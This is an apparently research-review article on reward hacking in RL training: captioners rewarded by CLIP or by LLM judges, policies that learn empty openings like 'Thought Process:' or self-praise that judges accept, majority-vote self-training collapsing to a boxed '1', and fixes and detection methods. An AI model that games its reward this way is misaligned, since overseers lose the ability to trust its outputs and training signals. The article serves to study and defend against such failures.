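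*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) describes the weakness of rewards based on overlap with human captions. People who caption an image briefly tend to name its most prominent objects, so mostly common phrases earn credit. One of the paper's test images shows cyclists passing a restaurant with a blue sign. All five human captions mention the bicycles or their riders, one mentions the restaurant, and none mentions the sign. A captioner that mentions the sign gets no credit for it, and the extra words can dilute its overlap with the human captions. CIDEr gives rare phrases more weight, but this doesn't help because a phrase counts only if it appears in a human caption. The model trained on CIDEr wrote "a group of people riding bikes down a city street", which is true but would fit thousands of photographs.

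In the paper's experiments, training on CIDEr did not make captions more specific. The captioner first learned to imitate human captions and then trained on CIDEr, which raised its CIDEr score from 110.3 to 124.9. When a separate model used each caption to search for its image, it ranked the right image first 21.8% of the time before the CIDEr training and 20.9% after, compared with 29.5% for human captions. This is a milder form of the later failures, since the captions stayed true and still depended on the image. Huang and colleagues' runs with ROUGE-L, a formula similar to CIDEr, also produced modest changes and no collapse on PixMoCap.

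The 2022 paper replaced the formula with a similarity score from CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of image-text pairs from the web. CLIP turns an image and a text each into a list of numbers, and the score rises as the two lists point in more similar directions. The reward uses no human captions. Training subtracted a baseline from each caption's score, which was the score of the caption the captioner produced by choosing the most likely word at each step. As with GRPO's group average, only differences between captions of the same image counted.

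Captions became much more specific. When a model used them to search for the images they described, the right image came first 42.5% of the time, well above the figure for human captions. This result somewhat overstates the improvement, because the search model was also a version of CLIP and may share the reward model's quirks. But the captions also included more of the words that people had used to describe image backgrounds, a measure that didn't involve CLIP. Recall of those words rose from 13.1 under CIDEr to 20.8 under the new reward.

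At the same time, the language broke down, and the CIDEr score fell to 11.2. The caption of an airport described rows of parked planes and fog, then ended with "motion position area motionn". The caption of the cyclists mentioned a restaurant, an advertisement and a red brick building, then ended with "motion stance p". These are only two examples, but they accurately describe quite different scenes and then add the same stray word, "motion", as part of a generic ending.

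According to the paper, CLIP never learned to model language, so its score barely depends on whether a sentence is grammatical. This explains why nonsense wasn't penalized, but not why "motion" in particular appeared. Perhaps the word slightly raised CLIP's similarity score for a wide range of images, but the paper doesn't measure that.

To address the stray endings, the team added a grammar score to the reward. They made flawed copies of human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, then trained an addition to CLIP to tell the originals from the copies. With the new reward, the stray endings disappeared from the examples and CIDEr recovered to 71.0. The right image ranked first 35.8% of the time, less often than with the similarity score alone but more often than for human captions. People preferred the new captions to the CIDEr-trained model's 51.0% of the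 time and had the opposite preference 30.8% of the time.

The grammar score doesn't depend on the image, but it worked because the similarity score did. In Huang and colleagues' test with four fixed criteria, the rest of the reward was tied much less closely to the image, so a rule against one kind of bad text could help less. The 2022 paper also tried adding CIDEr to the similarity score. That preserved the grammar, but the right image came first only 24.4% of the time, so the pull towards common phrases outweighed the similarity score.

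### Model size and judge strength

In Huang and colleagues' runs, the larger captioner was less prone to replacing descriptions with self-praise. The same judge scored every model, so a paragraph of self-praise should have received about the same score whichever model wrote it. But the larger models described images better before training: the 2B, 3B and 7B models won 28.8%, 34.0% and 54.0% of comparisons with human captions on PixMoCap. If the judge's scores followed the same order, self-praise could more easily outscore the smaller models' descriptions.

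Another possible reason is that the 2B model belongs to an older generation of Qwen models than the other two. The models may also have differed in how often they wrote self-praise before training. Huang and colleagues report that the behavior appeared "eventually", so a single pass through the images may have been too short for it to emerge in the 7B model, and they don't report a longer run.

A 7B judge rewarded self-praise from 2B and 3B captioners, so using a judge larger than the captioner did not prevent the problem. Judge size also did not determine the direction of the bias, since Xing and colleagues' two judges each had 3 billion parameters but pushed caption length in opposite directions. Every judge in these failed runs was small by current standards, and neither team tried a stronger one with the same overall-score prompt and the same captioner. Huang and colleagues used a 72B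 judge, but only to apply their image-specific criteria, where it made little difference. It is still unknown whether a much stronger judge would give high marks to a caption that merely praises itself.

Neither team reports the scores its judge gave to the stock text and to accurate captions of the same images, and nobody else has published this comparison. Huang and colleagues state that the self-praise received high rewards, and the outcome of training suggests that it received higher ones than description did. The comparison could be made without further training by attaching the final text from a collapsed run to a few hundred images and having the judge score it alongside the untrained model's captions and the human ones. Repeating this with judges of several sizes, with and without the image and the reference, would show which of these factors led the judge to score self-praise above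 description.

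## Does giving the judge the correct answer prevent the failure?

The smaller captioners still praised themselves when the judge's prompt included a reference caption. But captions are hard to compare, because two good captions of one image can have little in common. Questions with one correct answer are easier to judge, since the judge only has to check whether the model's answer matches the reference. But *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that trained on such questions and ended up answering almost none of them.

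### A run that ended in empty openings

The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on 30,000 questions and generated four answers to each. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the reference and output yes or no, which gave a reward of 1 or 0. The update rule was REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm related to GRPO, with a KL penalty of weight 0.01.

During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy's divergence from its starting model rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. Its entire answer to 94.26% of them was "Thought Process:", and nearly all the other answers were similar openings with no solution. The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

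With a yes-or-no reward, the average reward for a stock answer is the share of questions on which the judge accepts it. The average reward for an honest attempt is roughly the share of questions the policy answers correctly. If the judge accepts the stock answer on 90% of questions, that answer gets a higher average reward than honest attempts for any policy that answers fewer than 90% correctly.

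### How often judges accept an empty answer

Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten responses that contained no answer. Four were blank or a punctuation mark, and six were openings such as "Thought process:", some in other languages. The table shows how often each judge accepted these responses as correct, as a percentage averaged over the ten.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet |
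|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR (questions from many subjects) | 51.4 | 10.4 | 0.7 |
| NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions) | 62.3 | 20.2 | 2.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 87.6 | 21.5 | 4.7 |
| MATH (high-school mathematics) | 78.7 | 17.5 | 25.6 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 54.0 | 3.6 | 28.2 |
| Average | 66.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 |

Some individual responses did much better than these averages. The most successful one fooled Claude 4 on 57.7% of MATH questions.

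All three judges are accurate on ordinary answers, scoring between 94% and 95% on VerifyBench, a test of judges that have a reference answer. A developer who chose a judge by that test would have had no reason to avoid the one that ruined the training run.

An average rate of 12% or 15% can still matter, because the rate on hard questions can be much higher. As the judge, Claude 4 accepted "Thought process:" on 34.4% of AIME problems and 2.6% of GSM8K problems. A small policy that could solve one AIME problem in twenty would earn about seven times as much reward by writing the phrase instead. On GSM8K, which small models mostly solve, it would lose nearly all its reward by doing so. In a mixed training set, the policy could therefore learn to write the phrase on hard questions first, and the behavior could then spread to easier ones through the policy's shared parameters.

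### Why a judge might accept nothing as a match

Larger judges were not consistently safer in these tests. Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 judges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest empty responses, but its verdicts on ordinary answers barely agreed with GPT-4o's. Acceptance of empty responses was much higher at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, low at 7 and 14 billion, and higher again at 32 and 72 billion. The 7B judge's acceptance rate averaged 12.6%, less than a fifth of the 72B judge's.

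The researchers suggest that the largest judges solve the question themselves, then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. The two match, so the judge outputs "yes". The researchers occasionally saw Claude 4 do this, but they offer the explanation as a hypothesis.

Their test of step-by-step reasoning gives the hypothesis some support. They asked four judges to reason before each verdict, and took the majority of five verdicts. The 72B judge's average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the 7B judge's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. With reasoning, the 7B judge accepted empty responses on 87.6% of GSM8K questions, 51.6% of MATH questions and 4.2% of AIME questions. The rates fell in the same order for the other three judges, another Qwen and two Llama 3 models. GSM8K is the easiest of these datasets and AIME the hardest, so the judges accepted empty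 responses most often on the problems they were most likely to be able to solve. Since reasoning and voting were introduced together, the test can't separate their effects.

Removing the question from the prompt, which leaves the judge nothing to solve, had a larger effect. The 72B judge's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something other than solving the question must explain most of the errors there. Removing the question also makes judging harder outside mathematics, where a judge often needs it to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

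A judge can also mistakenly treat the policy's response as if it contained the reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy wrote only an opening brace. In its written reasoning, the judge treated the brace as a set containing 0.3 and concluded that the response was equivalent to the reference answer.

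The same paper reports a far lower error rate for Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted isolated symbols only 0.4% of the time. Different prompts may explain much of the gap. Huang, Zeng and colleagues omitted the question from the prompt when they tested the accuracy of judges without special training, and they may have done the same here. Their larger general-purpose judges also tended to make fewer errors than their smaller ones, so the poor performance of large judges in the other study probably depends on the prompt.

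A stronger judge also helped in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compared two judges that checked answers against lists of criteria. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the training reward stayed close to the verdict of a panel of reference judges. The policy trained with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, peaked partway through training.

### Retraining the judge on empty answers

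Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by showing it empty answers labeled as wrong. They started from an existing collection of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's response and a yes-or-no label from Qwen2.5-72B. The repair then took four steps:

1. They drew 20,000 questions at random from the collection and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each.
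2. They kept only the first sentence of each solution. One such sentence lists the averages to calculate from a table of donations and stops there.
3. They labeled all 20,000 sentences "no" and checked that none matched the ten test responses.
4. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to predict the labels of all 180,000 examples.

The repaired 7B judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, and the 32B judge accepted them 0.8% of the time. The repair did little harm to ordinary judging. The repaired 7B judge scored 94.5% on VerifyBench, compared with 95.0% for a 7B judge trained only on the original 160,000 examples.

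That comparison judge already accepted empty responses only 1.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the general-purpose 7B model. So most of the improvement seems to have come from training on ordinary examples of judging, although the two judges also had different prompts. The added sentences mattered more in the worst case, lowering the highest acceptance rate for any response on any dataset from 11.5% to 2.9%.

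Zhao and colleagues don't report training a policy against either repaired judge. The 0.1% figure covers only ten fixed texts, and the earlier audits of judges also used fixed texts. A policy in training produces far more answers, about 120,000 in their own collapsed run, and might find another text that the repaired judge accepts.

The team searched 1.5 million short entries for ones similar in meaning to the known openings, and several of these also fooled an unrepaired judge, GPT-4o. A list of banned phrases would therefore offer little protection.

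### Newer judges and newly found texts

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested the same ten responses on newer judges. It counted a question as a failure if the judge accepted any of the ten, so its figures are higher than averages over the ten would be. Qwen3-30B failed on 79% to 98% of questions, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.3 70B on 33% to 99%. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

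The team also searched for new texts, using each judge's predictions of likely next words. This method favors ordinary-looking text that a policy might write. For the six general-purpose judges, at least one of the texts worked on more than 90% of questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

The repaired 7B judge from the earlier study was much harder to fool. At least one of the new texts fooled it on 2% to 10% of questions, and none did when Li and colleagues added the texts to an incorrect solution instead of replacing the solution with them. The repair evidently covers more than the phrases it was tested on, but a policy could still learn to exploit the remaining failures on questions that it almost never answers correctly.

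### Policies trained against a repaired judge

Li and colleagues trained policies against their own repaired judge, a version of Qwen3-30B that they had retrained on 10,000 examples. Half of the examples were correct answers in untidy formats. The other half included their new texts, the same texts inside plausible solutions, and realistic wrong answers.

The policy was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, trained with GRPO on 500 MATH problems. Each run produced 8,000 answers, and the team called the run a collapse if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones.

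| Result on MATH, ten runs per judge | Original judge | Repaired judge |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that collapsed | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong answers accepted per run, on average | 655 | 42 |
| Runs that ended with answers under 30 words | 5 | 2 |

On GSM8K, three of ten runs collapsed with the original judge and none with the repaired one. The policy had learned to write nothing, and across both datasets, 88% of the wrong answers that the original judge accepted were empty. According to Li and colleagues, the repair stopped this even though the texts they had found did not cover empty answers. The number of empty answers accepted fell from 11,594 to 74.

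This is the most direct evidence that retraining a judge on empty answers can prevent collapse, but it comes mostly from a very weak policy, which had much to gain from tricking the judge. When a 7B policy trained against the original judge, the judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong answers in three runs, all below the threshold for collapse. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about whether retraining the judge would still prevent collapse with a strong policy that trained for longer.

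They also found that a judge can do well on a fixed test and still fail when it supplies the reward. General-Verifier, a judge that another team built for checking answers, was among the hardest to fool with the new texts, which worked on fewer than 4% of questions in every dataset. Yet all five training runs that used it for the reward collapsed. The policy wrote unfinished solutions with no answer, and the judge invented an answer for them and accepted it. The same judge worked well for Huang, Zeng and colleagues, who trained a 7B policy and used the judge only when a rule-based checker had rejected an answer. Whether a judge's weakness leads to collapse evidently also depends on the policy and the rest of the training setup.

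*Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent trained with a judge that compared its actions with known correct ones. The agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept wrong results. Adding a general check on style stopped this in later training runs.

### Better accuracy did not make judges safer

Retraining a judge on ordinary answers can make it easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues retrained a 1.5B judge, which then recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rule-based checker had missed, up from 49%. After about 450 steps of training a 7B policy against the retrained judge, the reward suddenly rose, and GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's answers later fell steeply. The policy had learned to write single symbols or long strings of gibberish. The original judge was also easy to fool in fixed tests,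 but no policy exploited it during the experiment.

They found that a 3B classifier that gives its verdict without writing any reasoning was much more robust. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's over 550 steps, and they recommend such classifiers for training.

The recommendation doesn't hold in every case. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) also used a classifier with access to the reference answer, and it scored 89.4% on the mathematics part of VerifyBench. When they trained a 1.5B policy against this classifier, the reward came close to the maximum of 1, but the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 54.9% to 38.9%. These results show that the classifier was rewarding wrong answers, but the fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that the answers had become generic.

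Hong and colleagues prevented the fall by updating the judge throughout training. At each step, a rule-based checker picked out a correct answer that the policy had just written. A second model rewrote the answer to reach a wrong result, and the judge was trained to score the original above the rewrite. With these updates, the policy's accuracy rose to 58.0%. The judge's own accuracy on the fixed test stayed at about 89.7%, almost the same as the frozen judge's, so the test scores did not distinguish the judge that ruined training from the one that improved it.

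Their method needs a checker that can reliably identify some correct answers. In mathematics, a program can do this by comparing two numbers or formulas, but no such program can confirm that a paragraph describes a photograph. The simpler fix, labeling empty texts as wrong, would be easier to apply to captioning. The labeled examples would have to include fluent self-praise as well as short openings, and none of these teams tried that with a judge of captions.

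## What happens when the reward contains no outside check at all?

A reference answer gives a judge at least one fact from outside the model being trained. Some training methods use no such fact, because correct answers are expensive and for some tasks nobody has them. These methods compute the reward from the model's own outputs or, in some experiments, from a random number generator.

Under majority agreement, the trainer samples several answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. A confidence reward is higher when the model's next-token predictions concentrate on a few candidates. A random reward is set by a coin toss for each answer. Nearly all the experiments use questions with short final answers that a program can compare, so their results apply to descriptions only by analogy.

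### Settling on the most likely answer

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that when the reward is majority agreement on a single question, training drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

The proof follows one update. With learning rate η, the log-probability of y* changes by approximately

η Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y*|x)

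where the sum runs over all answers y. Only y* earns a reward, so every other term is zero. The remaining term is η π(y*|x) ‖∇log π(y*|x)‖², which cannot be negative. The log-probability of y* therefore keeps rising towards its ceiling of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 1. A rising quantity can stall below its ceiling, but the proof gives every answer its own adjustable parameter, and in that case the increments fade to nothing only as the probability approaches 1.

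Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, and the model answers 12 in 40% of samples, 15 in 35% and other numbers in the rest. Training makes it answer 12 every time, so its accuracy on that question falls from 35% to 0. If 12 had been correct, accuracy would have risen from 40% to 100%. Across many questions, accuracy moves towards that of the starting model's majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single sample.

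The proof assumes that the most common answer in a sample is the most likely one. But in a sample of 32 from this hypothetical model, the less likely answer, 15, would appear more often than 12 about a third of the time, so when two answers have similar probabilities, either could be the more common. The proof also ignores the KL penalty. Its most important simplification is that training on one question has no effect on any other.

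### One answer for every question

Under the proposition, a policy can give each question its own answer and repeat it in every sample. Its outputs would have no within-input diversity, but they would still depend on the question. A policy that answers "1" to every question also agrees with itself perfectly, so it earns the same full reward under majority agreement. Which of the two policies training ends with therefore depends on which is easier to reach.

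A simple calculation suggests why the shared answer can be easier. Suppose the most common honest answer to a question has a share m of the samples, and the policy starts writing "1" with probability p on every question, reducing all other answers proportionally. The honest answer's share shrinks to m(1 − p), so "1" becomes the most common answer once p exceeds m/(1 + m). That threshold is about 47% on an easy question with m = 0.9 and about 9% on a hard one with m = 0.1. Like the empty openings described earlier, "1" can therefore take over on hard questions first and spread from there. The part of the reward that depends on the text alone is fixed in the earlier decomposition, but here it grows as the shared answer becomes more common.

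Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, observed this outcome. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of math problems, with 16 problems per step, 32 answers per problem and a KL penalty weight of 0.001. They tested the trained model on other competition problems and compared it with a model trained on the correct answers.

| Training set | Best accuracy, compared with training on correct answers | When accuracy collapsed |
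|---|---|---|
| AIME, 919 problems | About equal | Not within ten passes, or about 570 steps |
| MATH, 12,000 problems | About equal | After more than two passes, or 1,500 steps |
| DAPO, 17,398 problems | About 75% of the final level | After a peak at 400 to 600 steps |

At its best, each run roughly doubled the starting model's accuracy. On DAPO, the hardest set, accuracy began to fall before the model had seen every problem once. As it fell, the self-assigned reward and the divergence from the starting model both rose sharply. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with a few incoherent fragments and a boxed "1". One complete response was the word "espionage", a dash and the boxed number. This is template collapse, because the fragments varied but the answer no longer depended on the problem. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

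Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model directly on small test sets, without the answers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its responses to nearly every problem converged on a single answer, as the proposition predicts. Accuracy stayed high, so the model had not adopted the same answer for every problem. The researchers conjecture that with so few problems, the model's responses to each one soon agree and the updates stop, whereas a large set keeps supplying new problems on which its responses differ.

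In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as the policy converged towards a single output. Only models with extra mathematical pre-training improved under majority agreement. Llama 3.2 3B improved when the team first fine-tuned it on worked reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems, but not when the fine-tuning examples contained only final solutions.

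### Why accuracy rises first

The proposition cannot account for all of the early improvement. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority agreement for 20 steps and tested it on 134 hard problems outside the training set. The model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them before training. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model must have learned something from other problems that helped it solve these.

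The proposed explanation depends on how errors add up within a batch. Correct labels would produce updates that partly share a direction across questions, so the sum of these updates over B questions eventually grows in proportion to B. If the errors from wrong labels point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only as √B, so the total error shrinks relative to the total correct update as the batch grows, even when many labels are wrong. But if the errors share a direction, their sum also grows in proportion to B, and a larger batch doesn't make the error relatively smaller.

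To test this, Wilson and colleagues took one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and calculated the update that each of several rewards would produce. The table shows how closely each update's expected direction matches that of the update from correct labels. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, although sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Match with correct labels |
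|---|---|
| Majority agreement | 0.997 |
| Correct labels, 20% flipped at random | 1.011 |
| Correct labels, 20% flipped by a rule based on length | 0.287 |
| Confidence | 0.902 |
| Confidence, adjusted for length | 0.969 |
| Length of the response | −0.415 |

The two sets of flipped labels contain the same share of errors, but only the errors that follow a common rule ruin the update. A bias towards one stock answer would be this kind of error, because it acts in the same direction on every question.

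Wilson and colleagues saw no collapse, but their run covered only about 5,100 questions, whereas the DAPO run peaked after 6,400 to 9,600. They found that the errors at different training steps were slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.030 compared with 0.001 for a random reward. On the 500-problem MATH test, correct labels raised the accuracy of the model's majority vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority agreement raised it to 77.2%. The gains for single answers were much closer, at 26 percentage points with correct labels and 24 with majority agreement. Majority agreement therefore mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more reliably, as the proposition would suggest, though it also produced some improvement that carried over between problems.

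### Stopping, freezing and choosing easier questions

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid the collapse. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small labeled set. One percent of DAPO, about 170 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point for all their tests. This works, but it brings back an outside check, though one that needs few labels.

Shafayat and colleagues also took the majority labels from the starting model and kept them fixed. Training stayed stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best the original method reached. With fixed labels, the model can no longer turn a stock answer into the majority label by repeating it. The answer "1" is rewarded only where the starting model's majority answer was 1. The labels work like reference answers with many mistakes in them. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that labels from the frozen model were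 nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the update that correct labels would give. They measured updates, whereas Shafayat and colleagues measured accuracy after a full run.

The third method trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the starting model's accuracy or by how often its samples agreed, which needs no labels. Neither version collapsed in three passes, about as many steps as one pass through the full set, and accuracy matched that of training on all the correct answers. The self-assigned reward quickly settled near 0.9, which left little to gain from a stock answer. Shafayat and colleagues expect that longer training could still cause a collapse.

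*Co-rewarding* (2025) adds rephrased versions of the questions. In its experiments, performance declined sharply on all three Qwen models when the reward was ordinary majority agreement, but stayed stable with rephrasing. Rephrasing makes it harder for a model to agree with itself by reacting to a question's wording. It doesn't rule out the stock answer, because a model that always writes "1" gives the same answer to every rephrasing.

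### Confidence, alone and in combination

A confidence reward can favor stock text more directly. When a model constantly repeats a phrase, it predicts that phrase with near certainty, so the phrase scores well whatever the question, and each repetition makes it more predictable. Rahman and colleagues found that training on confidence collapsed in every setting they tried, including those where majority agreement worked. Consistent with this, Wilson and colleagues found that the confidence reward's errors on Qwen3-1.7B-Base were far more aligned across questions than those of majority agreement. On two instruction-tuned Llama models, the length-adjusted confidence reward's match to the correct update was only 0.76 to 0.79.

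Rewarding a captioner for its own confidence could push it toward generic descriptions. An accurate caption has to contain names, numbers and positions that differ from picture to picture, and these words are the hardest for a model to predict. A sentence about how detailed the description is would be easy to predict for any picture. No team in these experiments trained a captioner on its own confidence, so this remains a prediction.

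Zhang and colleagues proposed a reward called CoVo, which combines several internal signals and looks at the reasoning as well as the final answer. For each step of a solution, it computes how likely the model considers each of the answers that appeared in the sample. The reward then combines three quantities:

- Consistency is the share of steps at which the solution's own final answer is the likeliest.
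- Volatility is how far into the solution another answer was last the likeliest, and it lowers the reward.
- A curiosity bonus pays for improbable wording, with a correction to stop a few very rare tokens from dominating.

Correct solutions differ from wrong ones on the first two measures. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones, while volatility averaged 0.31 and 0.82 respectively. The gain from training on these measures was small. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on the MATH test with CoVo, 67.8% with majority agreement and 67.4% with GRPO on correct answers. CoVo's lead over majority agreement amounts to two problems out of 500. Without the curiosity bonus, CoVo scored 68.0%.

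In the training curves published by Zhang and colleagues, CoVo's reward stays accurate while the majority-agreement reward becomes less accurate. But the degenerate policy of ending every response with "1" would still earn a high score, because "1" would be the most likely answer at every step, giving perfect consistency and no volatility. Putting random words before the answer would also earn the curiosity bonus. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote this kind of text. CoVo may make that policy harder to reach, but a single pass of training is too short to show whether CoVo prevents it. Combining internal signals helps only if at least one of them penalizes the stock answer, and none of these three does.

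### Rewards from a coin toss

A random reward contains even less information than one based on agreement or confidence, but it does not favor generic outputs. Every output has the same expected reward, so the random reward does not push training in any consistent direction.

Individual runs still move, because a limited number of tosses rarely balances exactly, but runs with different tosses drift in different directions. A judge that scores a stock sentence slightly above accurate captions pushes every run the same way at each step, and the pushes accumulate. Majority agreement lies between these cases. It doesn't initially favor "1", "0" or any other stock answer, but it starts to favor one as soon as that answer becomes common.

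Random rewards have nevertheless raised some models' scores substantially. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise notes experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

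One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Another explanation is that GRPO's clipping rule slightly favors behavior that was already common, even when the reward is neutral. Researchers disagree about whether this effect is large enough to matter.

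*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems that memorized test answers cannot fully explain. The researchers compared two versions of OLMo 2 7B, one saved at the end of general pre-training and the other shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun training it on higher-quality, task-focused text. Each version wrote a set of responses, to which the researchers assigned random rewards. They then trained both versions on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination, so that within each set the two versions learned from identical texts and rewards.

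| Responses written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets, so the difference must come from the starting model. The gap between the average and the best run also matters in practice, because a team could not tell which run had reached 80% without testing all of them on problems with known answers.

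The prompt also mattered. Mao, Yu and colleagues took a somewhat later version of the model and replaced every training question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction with random tokens too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in every run. The instruction asked for written reasoning and specified the answer format, so some of the improvement may have come from the model applying skills it already had in the form the test required. The team saw the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

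## How can one detect outputs that ignore the input?

One can't tell from the reward that a policy has stopped describing its input, because the reward rises while this happens. In the majority-agreement run where the policy ended up answering every problem with a boxed "1", the self-assigned reward rose as accuracy fell.

Even a reward based on correct answers can hide the problem. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), researchers trained a vision-language model to answer questions about images. In a second version, they added a caption of each image to the prompt, so the model could read the answer from the text. The models trained with captions earned the reward just as well, with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99 by step 30. But their accuracy with the image alone rose by only 0.120 during training, compared with 0.323 for the models trained without captions.

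Many teams also monitor entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, but it can stay high during template collapse, when the policy keeps rephrasing the same empty text.

### Two sources of variety

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues explain this blind spot with a standard identity from information theory. If X is the input and Z the output, then

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the total variety of the outputs, or how hard it is to predict an output without knowing its input. H(Z|X), the within-input diversity, is the uncertainty that remains once the input is known. I(X;Z), the input dependence, is the uncertainty that knowing the input removes.

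Suppose a captioner sees 64 photographs equally often. If it has four captions for each photograph, all equally likely and none shared, it writes 256 different captions. That gives 8 bits of total variety, of which 2 bits are within-input diversity and 6 bits are input dependence. If it instead draws uniformly from the same 256 versions of self-praise for every photograph, the total is still 8 bits, but all of it is within-input diversity.

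These are two of the four regimes that Wang and colleagues describe. The table applies all four to the hypothetical captioner.

| Regime | What the captioner writes | Within-input diversity | Input dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | Four captions of its own for each photograph | 2 bits | 6 bits |
| Compressed reasoning | One caption of its own for each photograph | 0 bits | 6 bits |
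| Template collapse | 256 versions of self-praise, shared by all photographs | 8 bits | 0 bits |
| Low-entropy collapse | One sentence for all photographs | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Entropy monitors usually track within-input diversity, so they would rate template collapse as the healthiest of the four.

A policy can also collapse partially. Wang and colleagues prove that if a policy replaces a share α of its outputs with text drawn from a common template, its input dependence falls to at most (1 − α) times its earlier value. If the first captioner wrote self-praise half the time, its input dependence would be at most 3 bits.

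### Matching outputs to inputs

Nobody can calculate input dependence exactly for long texts, because there are too many possible texts to sum over. Wang and colleagues estimate it by testing whether each output can be traced to its input:

1. Take a batch of inputs and the outputs that the policy wrote for each.
2. For every output, calculate how probable the policy would find that exact text under each input in the batch.
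3. Count a match if the output is most probable under its true input.
4. Divide the number of matches by the number of outputs.

The test needs no second model and no new text, but it takes extra computation. With 8 inputs and 16 outputs for each, the policy has to score all 128 outputs under each of the 8 inputs, for a total of 1,024 scores.

If the outputs reveal nothing about their inputs, the true input ranks first only by chance, which is 1.56% of the time with 64 inputs. The main training runs in *RAGEN-2* used 8 inputs per step, and the chance level for a batch of that size is 12.5%.

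The next table shows the test applied to three photographs and two hypothetical policies, each of which wrote one text per photograph. The scores are natural logarithms of probabilities, so a score closer to zero means a more probable text.

| Policy | Text written for | Score under dog photo | Score under train photo | Score under cake photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Dog | −20 | −32 | −30 |
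| Healthy | Train | −35 | −22 | −33 |
| Healthy | Cake | −31 | −34 | −21 |
| Collapsed | Dog | −20.1 | −20.0 | −20.2 |
| Collapsed | Train | −22.3 | −22.2 | −22.4 |
| Collapsed | Cake | −20.8 | −20.7 | −20.9 |

Each of the healthy policy's captions is most probable under its own photograph, so all three match. The collapsed policy praises each photograph in different words, but all three texts happen to be slightly more probable under the train photograph. Only the text written for the train matches, so the match rate is one in three, the same as chance.

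The same scores also give an estimate of within-input diversity, which is the negative of the average score under the true input. This estimate is 21.0 for the healthy policy and 21.1 for the collapsed one, so monitoring entropy would not reveal the collapse.

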